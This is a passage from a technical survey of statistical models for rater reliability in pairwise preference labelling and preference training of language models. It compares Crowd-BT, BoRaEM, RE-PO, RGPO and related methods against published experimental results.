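| Score gap | Bradley-Terry rater | Crowd-BT, $\eta$ = 0.8 | Boltzmann-rational, $\beta$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 95% |

The two imperfect raters look alike up to a gap of about 2. Beyond that, the Crowd-BT rater levels off at 80%, while the Boltzmann-rational rater keeps improving. Crowd-BT therefore describes a rater whose lapses are unrelated to difficulty, and the Boltzmann-rational model describes one who considers every comparison but judges imprecisely.

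*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses similar models for language-model preference data. In one, a rater either answers carefully or tosses a coin, much as in MACE. With two options, this is the same as Crowd-BT with an $\eta$ of at least 0.5. The other is the Boltzmann-rational model. The paper interprets the rater's parameter as effort in both, so effort could appear in the data in either form. Telling the two models apart requires comparisons with an obvious winner, because they give nearly the same choice probabilities on close ones.

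The choice of formula also determines how much a single mistake distorts the fit. At a gap of 10, the Crowd-BT rater in the table picks the worse response 20% of the time, and the Boltzmann-rational rater 0.7% of the time. If a generally good rater misclicks on an obvious comparison, Crowd-BT can accommodate the error with little change to its estimates. The Boltzmann-rational model gives the error a very low probability, so fitting it will lower the rater's estimated competence or pull the two scores together.

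In Jin and colleagues' simulations, however, whether a model included competence mattered far more than which formula it used. Three precise raters and six noisy ones compared 20 items. Jin and colleagues scored the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for a reversed one. Where the two groups differed most and data were plentiful, plain Bradley-Terry scored 0.879, Crowd-BT 0.962 and HBTL 0.964. When a third of the raters reversed their preferences, plain Bradley-Terry fell to 0.614, while Crowd-BT scored 0.967 and HBTL 0.966. Crowd-BT matched HBTL closely even though the simulated labels came from HBTL's formula.

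The differences between models were smaller on real data. Jin and colleagues asked 199 crowdworkers which of two countries had more people, with pairs drawn from 15 countries. Their tau values imply that plain Bradley-Terry ordered 92 of the 105 country pairs correctly, Crowd-BT 93 and HBTL 94. Both competence models are still standard baselines, for instance in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026).

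In either model, if an item wins every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as the item's score grows, so no finite score maximizes it. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary item that beats each real item once and loses to each once. They also suggest starting the fit with every $\eta_k$ at 1 if the raters are better than chance on average. If many raters are no better than chance, they recommend setting the starting values from a handful of comparisons with known answers.

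### Biases with a direction

Someone who often clicks on the left-hand response makes predictable errors, which neither model can represent. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, proposed Factor-BT for such cases:

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2) = a_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-a_k)\,\sigma(v_k \cdot x)$$

With probability $a_k$, rater $k$ responds to the items' scores. Otherwise, the rater responds to irrelevant features of the task, such as screen position. For screen position, $x$ is 1 if response 1 is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and $v_k$ represents which side the rater favors and how strongly.

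Suppose a rater responds to the scores 70% of the time and otherwise clicks left 90% of the time. At a score gap of 2, they pick the better response 89% of the time when it is on the left and 65% of the time when it is on the right. A right-hand choice is stronger evidence because it goes against the rater's habit. It is 5.7 times as likely when the right-hand response is better as when it is worse, while the corresponding ratio for a left-hand choice is 2.5. Crowd-BT does not account for position and would give both choices a ratio of 3.3.

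Bugakova and colleagues added simulated workers who always clicked left to the reading-difficulty data, up to as many as there were real workers. Only Factor-BT's accuracy stayed stable. They also asked workers to compare Google's first page of search results with Yandex's fifth, which Google should win. As they added left-clickers, only Factor-BT and plain Bradley-Terry kept ranking Google higher. The results were less clear in another search comparison, where half of the added spammers clicked left and half always chose Yandex. Crowd-BT looked steadier than Factor-BT in that comparison, and Bugakova and colleagues say the case needs further study.

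Factor-BT can only correct for features that somebody has listed in advance as irrelevant. Screen position is safe to list, but response length is not, because a rater may have good reasons to prefer short answers.

A model called BARP (Bias-Aware Ranking from Pairwise comparisons) handles raters who favor one group of items, such as job candidates of one gender. In the simplest case, it adds a constant to the score gap:

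$$P_k(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(r_i - r_j + \theta_k(g_i - g_j)\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is item $i$'s score, $g_i$ is 1 if the item belongs to the reference group and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_k$ is rater $k$'s bias toward that group. With a bias of 1, the rater treats an item from the reference group as equal to one from the other group whose score is 1 higher. The bias matters little when the gap in scores is large. If the other item's score is 6 higher, the rater still picks it 99% of the time. In Factor-BT, by contrast, the rater follows habit instead of the scores equally often, whatever the gap.

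BARP can detect raters who are more biased than others, but comparisons alone can't reveal a bias that everyone shares. If we add 1 to every rater's $\theta_k$ and subtract 1 from the score of every item in the reference group, all the probabilities stay the same. A shared bias toward a group therefore looks just like a real difference in quality. We can separate the two by assuming that true scores are unrelated to group membership. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which presents the method, acknowledges that discrimination in society may make them related and that a rater's bias may not be constant within a group.

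### How BoRaEM fits competence and scores together

In August 2026, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, presented an algorithm called BoRaEM, which fits the Boltzmann-rational model by EM. If rater $s_i$ gave label $i$, choosing item $w_i$ over item $l_i$, the likelihood of all $N$ labels is:

$$L(r, \beta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(\beta_{s_i}(r_{w_i} - r_{l_i})\big)$$

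If we knew the competences, estimating the scores would be an ordinary logistic regression, where any peak in the likelihood is the highest one. The same would be true if we knew the scores and were estimating the competences. When both are unknown, the model multiplies one unknown by another, so the likelihood can have several peaks.

BoRaEM simplifies each step by giving every label a hidden positive number, $\omega_i$, from what statisticians call a Pólya-Gamma distribution. If we write $z$ for a competence times a score gap, then:

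$$\sigma(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{z/2}\int_0^\infty e^{-\omega z^2/2}\,p(\omega)\,d\omega$$

Averaging over $\omega$ gives back the logistic function exactly. With $\omega$ fixed, the logarithm of the expression inside the integral, including the factor in front, is a constant plus $z/2 - \omega z^2/2$, a parabola whose peak we can find with simple algebra. Unlike the hidden variables in Dawid-Skene, which are the correct answers, $\omega$ is only a mathematical device and doesn't represent anything about the raters or the items.

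The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start every competence at 0.8 and every score at 0.
2. For each label, calculate $z_i$ from the current estimates and replace the hidden number by its average, $\kappa_i = \tanh(z_i/2)/(2z_i)$, or 1/4 if $z_i$ is 0.
3. Alternate between two updates until they settle. One finds all the scores at once by solving a system of linear equations. The other finds each rater's competence from the current score gaps, $d_i = r_{w_i} - r_{l_i}$:

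$$\beta_s = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

4. Fix the scale of the scores, as described below, and return to step 2. Stop when the likelihood barely improves.

The sums in step 3 run over rater $s$'s own labels. A gap is positive when the rater chose the higher-scored item and negative when they chose the lower-scored one. Suppose a rater judged four pairs whose scores differ by 2, and chose the higher-scored item three times. If we hold the scores fixed, the rater's competence moves from 0.8 to 0.60, then 0.56, and settles at 0.55. At that value, the model predicts a success rate of $\sigma(0.55 \times 2)$, or 75%, which matches the rater's three out of four.

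The software also includes a prior for raters with few labels. It is centered on zero and by default adds 1 to the denominator, so the first update gives 0.46 instead of 0.60.

Step 4 is necessary because doubling every score and halving every competence leaves all the probabilities unchanged. After each round, BoRaEM shifts the scores to have mean zero, rescales them to have root mean square 1, and adjusts the competences to compensate. The estimates only show how raters compare with one another, because a pool of uniformly sloppy raters judging very different items produces the same labels as a pool of precise raters judging similar ones. BoRaEM also has the same sign ambiguity as Dawid-Skene. It resolves this with a positive starting value of 0.8, which in effect assumes that most raters do better than chance.

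### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Step 3 is itself an optimization problem, and it could get stuck at a poor solution. Shejole and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every local optimum of this step lies within a bounded distance of the best one. They also argue that the whole algorithm, like EM in general, approaches a stationary point, where small changes bring no immediate improvement. Neither result guarantees that BoRaEM finds the global maximum of the likelihood, or that its estimates are close to the true scores and competences.

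The theorem's conditions are also far too strict for real datasets. It assumes that all scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the largest possible gap is 0.2. Even a perfect rater picks the better item only 55% of the time at that gap. The software's rescaling produces scores far outside that range.

The proof also requires many times more comparisons than the number of raters multiplied by the number of items. In the face-age data described below, that product is about 37 million, but there are only 250,249 comparisons. The proof further requires that the pairs each rater judges contain no loops, such as A with B, B with C and A with C. A rater who avoids loops can judge fewer distinct pairs than there are items, so a dataset can meet both conditions only if raters repeat the same pairs many times. The evidence for BoRaEM therefore has to come from experiments.

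### Tests against known answers

Shejole and colleagues tested the models on two crowdsourced datasets. In the first, 4,091 workers judged which of two faces looked older, using 9,150 photographs of people whose ages were known. In the second, 624 workers made 11,763 judgments about the reading difficulty of 472 passages with known reading levels. Accuracy is the percentage of item pairs that a method's final ranking puts in the right order.

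| | Face ages, accuracy | Reading difficulty, accuracy | Running time on face ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality (ignores raters) | 78.04% | 65.22% | 0.07 s |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.89 s |
| BARP | 79.08% | 68.19% | 51 s |
| Factor-BT | 79.16% | 69.47% | 169 s |
| HTCV | 79.17% | 69.30% | 41 s |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | **70.02%** | 138 s |
| HBTL | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 s |
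| BoRaEM | **79.21%** | 69.59% | 7 s |

On face ages, BoRaEM beats plain Bradley-Terry by only 0.2 percentage points, or one pair in 500. One likely reason the gain is small is that the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions about faces with a large age gap, which left fewer careless raters to find. BoRaEM is only 0.01 points ahead of HBTL, as we would expect, since both fit the same formula. Its clearest advantage over HBTL here is that it ran nearly 13 times as fast.

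Competence matters more on reading difficulty, where Crowd-BT gains almost two points over plain Bradley-Terry. This gain does not establish that the workers erred through lapses of attention, which Crowd-BT describes, rather than through imprecise judgment. Jin and colleagues used data from the same source and found HBTL slightly ahead of Crowd-BT, with a tau of 0.376 compared with 0.374. That difference is also too fragile to show how the workers erred, because these are each method's best results over several regularization settings, and Crowd-BT was ahead at one of those settings.

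Differences between the models are clearer when there are more bad raters. Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to both datasets and gave each spammer about as many comparisons as a real worker. Some spammers chose at random, some always favored one side, and some reversed the correct answer. Three tests each used one kind of spammer, and a fourth mixed the three kinds equally. Spammers made up as much as 44.4% of all workers.

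On face ages, BoRaEM, HBTL and HTCV held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and Factor-BT. Plain Bradley-Terry, Rank Centrality and BARP fell substantially. Pooling the labels fails here because it leaves the better item with only a small majority. When two items' scores differ by 2, a Bradley-Terry rater picks the better one 88% of the time. If 44.4% of the labels come from saboteurs who do the reverse, the better item wins only 54% of the time, so random variation can easily reverse the order. A model that gives the saboteurs a negative competence recovers the information in their labels. The simulated saboteurs acted independently, so the test doesn't cover coordinated attacks.

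In a harsher simulation, Shejole and colleagues drew competences evenly between −1 and 1, so about half of the raters tended to pick the worse item. Methods without a competence parameter did poorly however many comparisons they had, because the two halves of the pool cancelled each other out. The competence models did well, though because of the sign ambiguity, this means they recovered the ranking up to a possible reversal. Reversals probably affected Jin and colleagues' simulations too. In one setting with few comparisons, adding adversaries lowered HBTL's average tau from 0.81 to 0.71 and raised its standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.38. We would see roughly these changes if six of the 100 runs had reversed the ranking.

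Extra parameters can hurt performance when data are sparse. When Shejole and colleagues drew competences between 0 and 1, so that no rater was adversarial, plain Bradley-Terry and Rank Centrality beat the competence models when there were few comparisons. The smallest simulation had 2,000 comparisons from 500 raters, or four per rater. Jin and colleagues found a similar result when all nine of their raters were equally good and each judged about a fifth of the available comparisons. Plain Bradley-Terry scored 0.820, HBTL 0.807 and Crowd-BT 0.803. A developer who has few labels per rater and no reason to suspect adversarial raters may therefore do better with the plain model.

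Ages, reading levels and populations have answers that someone can look up, so these tests show that the models can recover a known truth. They don't show what low competence means when raters judge which response they prefer.

Items also recur far more often in the test datasets than in preference datasets. Each photograph appears in an average of about 55 comparisons. MultiPref has plenty of labels per rater, about 184, but only about two comparisons per prompt. A separate score for each response would rest on very little evidence, so a language-model developer needs a reward model that predicts scores from the text. Shejole and colleagues leave it to future work to estimate competence together with such a model.

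## Does weighting raters by estimated reliability produce better language models?

Most preference datasets have only one or a few labels per comparison, so there are few other labels to check a rater's against. A training method can instead compare each rater's labels with the predictions of the language model being trained. The model learns from everyone's labels, so it can predict which response a typical rater would prefer even when only one person judged the pair. If someone's labels keep contradicting these predictions, the method lowers its estimate of that person's reliability.

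The clearest evidence that this can work comes from classification tasks with answer keys. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, treat each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess among $K$ options:

$$P(\text{rater } i \text{ chooses } y) = \beta_i\, m_y + (1-\beta_i) \times \frac{1}{K}$$

Here $m_y$ is the probability that the model gives to label $y$. Training adjusts the model and each rater's expertise $\beta_i$ together. When each item had only one label, from a real crowdworker, majority vote and Dawid-Skene had nothing to combine, but REALM still beat ordinary training by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points of accuracy on three datasets. On a fourth, whose trained raters were about equally good, it gained at most 0.4 points, as we would expect if the benefit comes from distinguishing reliable raters from unreliable ones. REALM would probably gain less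 with an ordinary pool of raters than it did on the first three datasets, because Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool from the workers who agreed most and least with the answer key.

Preference labels usually have only two options, which makes expertise harder to estimate. In a simulated two-choice task, REALM ranked the raters correctly, but its $\beta$ estimates for raters who were right 90% of the time ranged from 0.28 to 0.44, when they should have been about 0.8.

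### How RE-PO weighs a label

RE-PO brings the same idea to preference training. It is essentially Crowd-BT with the language model's implied scores in place of a separate score for each item. Let $p$ be the model's current probability that the chosen response is truly better, and let $\eta_k$ be the estimated probability that rater $k$ reports the true preference. The probability that the label is correct is then:

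$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.9 chooses a response that has a 5% chance of being better, according to the model. The probability that the response is better and the rater is right is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The probability that it is worse and the rater is wrong is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The weight is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095) = 0.32.

RE-PO then trains the language model on both possible answers, in proportion to their probabilities:

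$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[w \log p + (1-w)\log(1-p)\big]$$

The rater's new reliability is the average weight of their labels. To avoid recalculating this over the whole dataset, the software moves the old estimate 10% of the way toward the rater's average weight in each batch where they appear. If the label above were the rater's only one in a batch, their reliability would fall from 0.90 to 0.84. Older labels quickly lose influence, so the estimate depends mostly on the last 10 to 20 batches that included the rater.

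With a weight of 0.32, the label counts as 32% of a vote for the chosen response and 68% of a vote for the rejected one. The loss is lowest when $p$ equals $w$, so the model moves from 5% toward 32%. This is still toward the rater's choice, although *RE-PO* describes it as flipping the direction of training. Because $w$ is greater than $p$ whenever the rater's reliability is above 0.5, training pushes against a rater's choices only if their reliability falls below 0.5. For other raters, a surprising label has less influence, but the model will still eventually adopt it unless other people's labels on similar text prevent that.

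Under the method's recovery theorem, the reliability estimates converge to the true values from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that already gives the true preference probabilities, which must not all be 50%. Real training has to learn preferences and rater reliability at the same time, and *RE-PO* acknowledges that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust the wrong labels.

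A controlled experiment closer to real conditions used GPT-4o's labels as the truth, added synthetic noise to them and trained a small model with half a billion parameters. The reliability estimates closely tracked the true values, both with one simulated rater and with two whose noise levels differed. The experiment didn't test raters whose preferences consistently differed from the others', and the method would count their labels as errors.

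### Losses that ignore who the rater is

Several simpler methods also reduce the influence of bad labels, without using rater identities. Label smoothing assumes that a fixed share $\epsilon$ of labels are wrong and trains on a blend of the recorded label and its reverse. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, training pushes the model toward a 90% probability that the chosen response is better, rather than 100%.

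Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the reversed label instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ is the DPO loss for the recorded label and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss for its reverse. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 1.125 times the first loss minus 0.125 times the second. If exactly 10% of labels are flipped at random, the result equals, on average, the loss that clean labels would have given. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, labels are wrong half the time and carry no information, and the formula divides by zero.

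The table shows how strongly one label changes the gap between the two responses' scores under each loss. A positive number means the label pushes the model toward the rater's choice rather than away from it. Label smoothing and rDPO use $\epsilon = 0.1$.

| Model's probability for the chosen response | DPO | Label smoothing | rDPO | RE-PO, reliability 0.9 | RE-PO, reliability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
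| 95% | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.33 | −0.21 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.49 | −0.10 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.27 | −0.03 |

DPO gives the most weight to labels that the model considers least probable, and these are also the most likely to be wrong. Label smoothing barely changes this weighting, and rDPO strengthens it, because rDPO corrects for errors on average across many labels without estimating whether any particular label is wrong. RE-PO gives little weight to a label with very low probability under the model. Hölder-DPO, another robust loss, is also designed to cancel the influence of extreme outliers, and it doesn't require the share of wrong labels to be known in advance.

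Other methods discard or reweight suspicious labels. According to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), ROPO alternates between training with a noise-tolerant loss and filtering out noisy samples. The paper's own method learns a function that weights each sample.

These methods can fail when errors follow a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), researchers flipped some of the labels in a human preference dataset and measured how often the trained model's implied scores favored the right response. With 40% of labels flipped at random, a robust loss called Dr.DPO scored 58.8% and plain DPO scored 57.0%. When the flips depended on response length, Dr.DPO scored 44.9%, below both plain DPO (52.0%) and chance. Real raters may plausibly favor long answers, so good results with random flips are weak evidence that a method can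 handle human error.

### Where RE-PO's gains come from

The main tests of RE-PO use AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with 805 instructions. A language model judges whether the trained model's answer beats a reference answer, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. On Mistral-7B, RE-PO raised this rate from 28.5% with plain DPO to 35.5%. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the rate from 40.8% to 44.1%, compared with 41.3% for label smoothing, 39.3% for Hölder-DPO and 37.3% for rDPO. RE-PO also works with three losses related to DPO. It improved the win rate in all eight combinations of loss and model, though label smoothing did better in two of them.

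The datasets in these tests don't record who gave each label, so RE-PO treated all labels as coming from one virtual rater and estimated a single reliability for the whole dataset. A label's weight depended only on that estimate and on how unlikely the label was under the model. The gains therefore can't have come from telling raters apart.

MultiPref identifies its 227 raters. Training on it with RE-PO instead of plain DPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%, and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. The gains were similar, at 4.1 and 2.7 points, with a DeepSeek model as the judge. These results don't establish that the rater identifiers helped, because the published comparison is only with plain DPO and doesn't include a RE-PO run that merges all 227 people into one virtual rater. The gains are also no larger than those RE-PO achieved elsewhere without identifiers.

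RE-PO's gains also depend on tuning. The headline 7-point gain on Mistral-7B came from the best of eight settings for the starting reliability and the speed of its updates. The other seven settings produced gains of 1.6 to 4.9 points.

In a less encouraging independent test, *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared several robust methods with plain DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, again without rater identities. A reward model acted as judge, and a score of 50% meant no improvement. RE-PO averaged 49.2% and rDPO 55.5%, the reverse of their order in RE-PO's own tests. Cho and colleagues' method came first with 60.5%. They were testing rivals to their own method with one fixed recipe, so RE-PO might have done better with more tuning. Still, a developer can't assume that RE-PO's published gains will carry over to a new setup.

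The same study shows a weakness in RE-PO, which treats each label as either right or reversed and so can't represent two equally good responses. PLC-DPO adds a third possibility, a tie, for which it discourages a large score gap between the responses. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equally rated responses, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons with plain DPO trained on the same data, while RE-PO won 51.6%. PLC-DPO seems less effective at identifying real ties. On MultiPref, its average tie weight was 0.100 for pairs that most raters called a tie and 0.081 for pairs on which they unanimously preferred one response.

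### RGPO: estimate first, then train

Huang and colleagues presented reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO) at the ICML conference in July 2026. RGPO estimates the raters' reliability before training, so it needs several labels per comparison. It runs Dawid-Skene with three possible true answers: response A is better, response B is better, or they tie. A rater's reliability is the average of the diagonal of their three-by-three confusion matrix. RGPO drops every comparison whose most probable answer is a tie and trains on the rest.

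A second step gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. It ignores tie votes, weights the other votes by reliability and calculates the share $P$ that favors response A. The comparison's weight in the loss is:

$$\tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right) + 1\right], \quad \text{where } H = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly agreement affects the weight. Suppose raters with reliabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 choose A and one with 0.5 chooses B. Then $P$ is 2.1/2.6 = 0.81, $H$ is 0.71 and, with the default $\lambda$ of 1, the weight is 0.64. A unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and an even split gets 0.50, so a comparison that divides reliable raters evenly would still count more than half as much as one on which they all agree.

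Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with two models, two datasets and three training losses. It raised the length-controlled win rate in all 12 combinations, with a median gain of 2.4 points. It also improved scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, in 10 of the 12. The largest gains came with SimPO, a DPO variant that had trained badly on HelpSteer2. With SimPO on that dataset, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 28.6% to 40.3%.

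The researchers also tested RGPO's parts separately, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B on MultiPref. The baseline gives every rater an equal vote.

| Training data and weights | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Equal votes, without low-confidence annotations | 36.08% | 45.20% |
| Equal votes, with agreement weights | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| Dawid-Skene labels, without agreement weights | 37.48% | 45.40% |
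| Full RGPO | 38.30% | 46.60% |

Most of the improvement came from the Dawid-Skene step. The agreement weights alone made almost no difference, though they added about a point when combined with the Dawid-Skene labels.

Some of these differences may be noise. Huang and colleagues used one random seed, and the length-controlled win rate varied between 36.1% and 39.1% as they changed $\lambda$, with no clear trend. That spread is slightly larger than RGPO's gain over the baseline. The best result came from the largest $\lambda$, which makes the weights nearly uniform.

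### Better labels or fewer contested pairs?

The Dawid-Skene step also changes which comparisons are used for training. Equal voting produced ties on 12.27% of MultiPref's comparisons, and RGPO produced ties on 29.03%. On HelpSteer2, the share rose from 11.71% to 31.90%. Both methods discard ties, so RGPO trained on 7,424 MultiPref comparisons, 19% fewer than the baseline's 9,177. Each training epoch also took 19% less time.

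RGPO may therefore help because it finds better answers, or because it removes pairs on which people disagree. Huang and colleagues tried to rule out a simple filtering effect by deleting annotations that raters had marked as guesses or "not confident". This removed 1,712 of 41,844 annotations, about 4%, yet training without them produced roughly half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard. A fairer test would discard as many comparisons as RGPO does, choosing those with the most evenly divided votes and ignoring who cast them.

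The HelpSteer2 results also raise doubts about the role of rater identity. The dataset has no rater identifiers, so Huang and colleagues treated each annotation's position in the list as a rater. All the first annotations became "rater 0", all the second ones "rater 1", and so on up to six. Each of these raters combines the work of many people. Their estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, and Huang and colleagues take this and other differences between positions as a sign that position carries useful information. Position may carry useful information, but not necessarily about people. For instance, if contested items received extra annotations, the later positions would contain harder items and look less reliable.

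RGPO's gains were about as large on HelpSteer2 as on MultiPref, and RE-PO's gains were similarly large with one virtual rater. We would expect this if both methods work mainly by giving less weight to contested or surprising labels. REALM's gains vanished when the raters were equally good, which fits better with a real benefit from identifying raters. Retraining on MultiPref with shuffled rater identifiers would test this directly, because any gains that remained could not depend on knowing which raters are reliable.

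Scores from automated judges can also hide losses for a minority of raters. AlpacaEval 2 gives each model one score, based on one judge's preferences. Suppose a third of the raters prefer short answers, and a method treats them as unreliable. If the judge's preferences match those of the other two-thirds, the score will rise even though a third of the raters now get answers they like less. Switching to another language model as judge doesn't help if its preferences are similar. To find out whether the trained model still reflects minority preferences, researchers would have to compare its choices with held-out labels from each group of raters.

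### Predicting what raters don't know

Methods like RE-PO also treat shared errors as evidence of reliability. If no rater in the pool can spot a false claim in a medical answer, the language model will learn to predict the raters' mistake. Correcting such errors requires information about what raters are likely to know.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model based on how closely a rater's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. When raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* considers people who misunderstand what an AI system did. It proposes interpreting their feedback based on what they believed happened, and analyzes when this still leaves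 their values ambiguous.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets a rater's rationality vary with context, so the same person could be modeled as precise on cooking questions and nearly random on tax law. It alternates between fitting this dependence and fitting the reward model, and calculates confidence bounds for the rewards. But if rationality multiplies the score gap, the scale ambiguity of the Boltzmann-rational model returns for each topic. Near-random answers about tax law could mean that people can't judge the responses, or that the responses are equally good. Distinguishing these explanations requires limits on how rationality and scores may vary, or outside evidence about expertise.

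### Feedback from ordinary users

Chatbot users often know more about their own questions than a hired rater would. Companies collect users' preferences by occasionally showing them two answers and asking which is better. But users have little reason to choose carefully, and companies can't easily ask them to repeat a judgment or slip in a test question.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If careful users prefer the stronger model's answer with average probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability:

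$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

With a $\mu$ of 0.74, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and someone clicking at random about 25 times. An EM algorithm uses these counts, but not the text, to estimate how attentiveness varies among users, and then how attentive each user is.

The counts can't determine both $\mu$ and $\eta$. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a $\mu$ of 0.6, or mostly careless with a $\mu$ of 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons labeled by experts.

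The test used 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. Compared with training on everyone, training on the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points. With a $\mu$ of 0.74, the win rate rose from 60% to 64%, while filtering by the users' true attentiveness gave 67%. When both answers came from the same model, $\mu$ was 0.5 and filtering didn't help, because attentive and inattentive users produced the same counts.

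Since all the simulated users made the same number of comparisons, this filter drops the fifth of users who chose the stronger model least often. Someone who carefully and consistently prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would be among the first removed. The simulation contained no such users, because every attentive choice came from the same reward model.

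## Can careless raters be told apart from raters with no settled preference?

When shown the same pair of responses twice, someone who clicks at random and someone who reads both but has no lasting opinion of them will each contradict themselves about half the time. A developer should retrain or remove the first person. The second is doing the job properly, and their inconsistency accurately reflects that they find the two responses about equally good.

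Developers have several checks for carelessness, and the table shows how six idealized raters would do on three of them. Obvious comparisons, such as a correct answer against gibberish, have a clear winner, and close comparisons don't.

| Rater | Picks the better response in an obvious comparison | Picks the same response when a close comparison is repeated | Picks the same response when the sides are also swapped |
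|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, settled preference | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Careful, no settled preference | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks left | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Copies a chatbot | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Careful, but reads "helpful" differently | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only comparisons with an obvious answer separate a rater who tosses a coin from a careful rater with no settled preference. The last two rows match the first, so none of these checks can find a rater who copies a chatbot or one who understands the question in an unusual way. A low fitted competence is also ambiguous, because it could come from a coin-tosser or from a careful rater who is indifferent where most others have strong preferences.

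### Questions with known answers

The simplest kind of known-answer question includes an instruction to choose a particular label. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three of these in every bundle of 30 posts and excluded anyone who failed two of the three. Such questions show whether a person is reading at all, but a rater can spot them while skimming and still not compare the other responses carefully.

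A golden question looks like any other comparison, but the developer already knows the answer. Liu and colleagues asked 90 paid raters to pick the safer response in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were checks, which were announced to half of the raters and hidden from the rest. Among raters with hidden checks, those who got both right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven comparisons, and those who missed at least one were 81.1% accurate. With announced checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

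Hidden checks therefore separated good raters from bad ones somewhat better, though the gap was less than one question in seven for both kinds of check. One of the announced checks was also flawed because it required raters to select the more harmful response, so a rater who missed that instruction could fail by doing the main task correctly.

Two questions are also too few to judge an individual rater. Someone who guesses at random passes both 25% of the time, and someone who reads half of the comparisons and guesses on the rest passes both 56% of the time.

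Known-answer questions can change how hard raters work, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. Liu and colleagues model a rater who chooses how much effort to make after learning what is required to earn a bonus. If the pass mark is 80%, a rater needs 90% accuracy for a 93% chance of passing a ten-question test, but only 85% for the same chance on a 100-question test. A longer test measures accuracy more precisely, so a rater well above the pass mark can let their accuracy fall closer to it and still probably pass.

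This limits how quickly extra questions reduce the variance of the pass-or-fail result. If effort stayed fixed above the pass mark, it would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, $n$. When raters adjust their effort, the variance shrinks at best in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, so going from 100 questions to 400 cuts it by only a little more than half. The experiment doesn't show whether checks raise effort in practice, because it had no group without checks.

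Liu and colleagues recommend testing raters with questions that have near-certain answers, and suggest using a reward model to find candidates. But the model's predictions reflect the preferences it was trained on, so it may also make near-certain predictions about matters of taste. A careful rater with unusual tastes would then fail the test. Comparisons in which one response contains a factual or logical error are safer tests of attention.

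### Repeats, runs and response times

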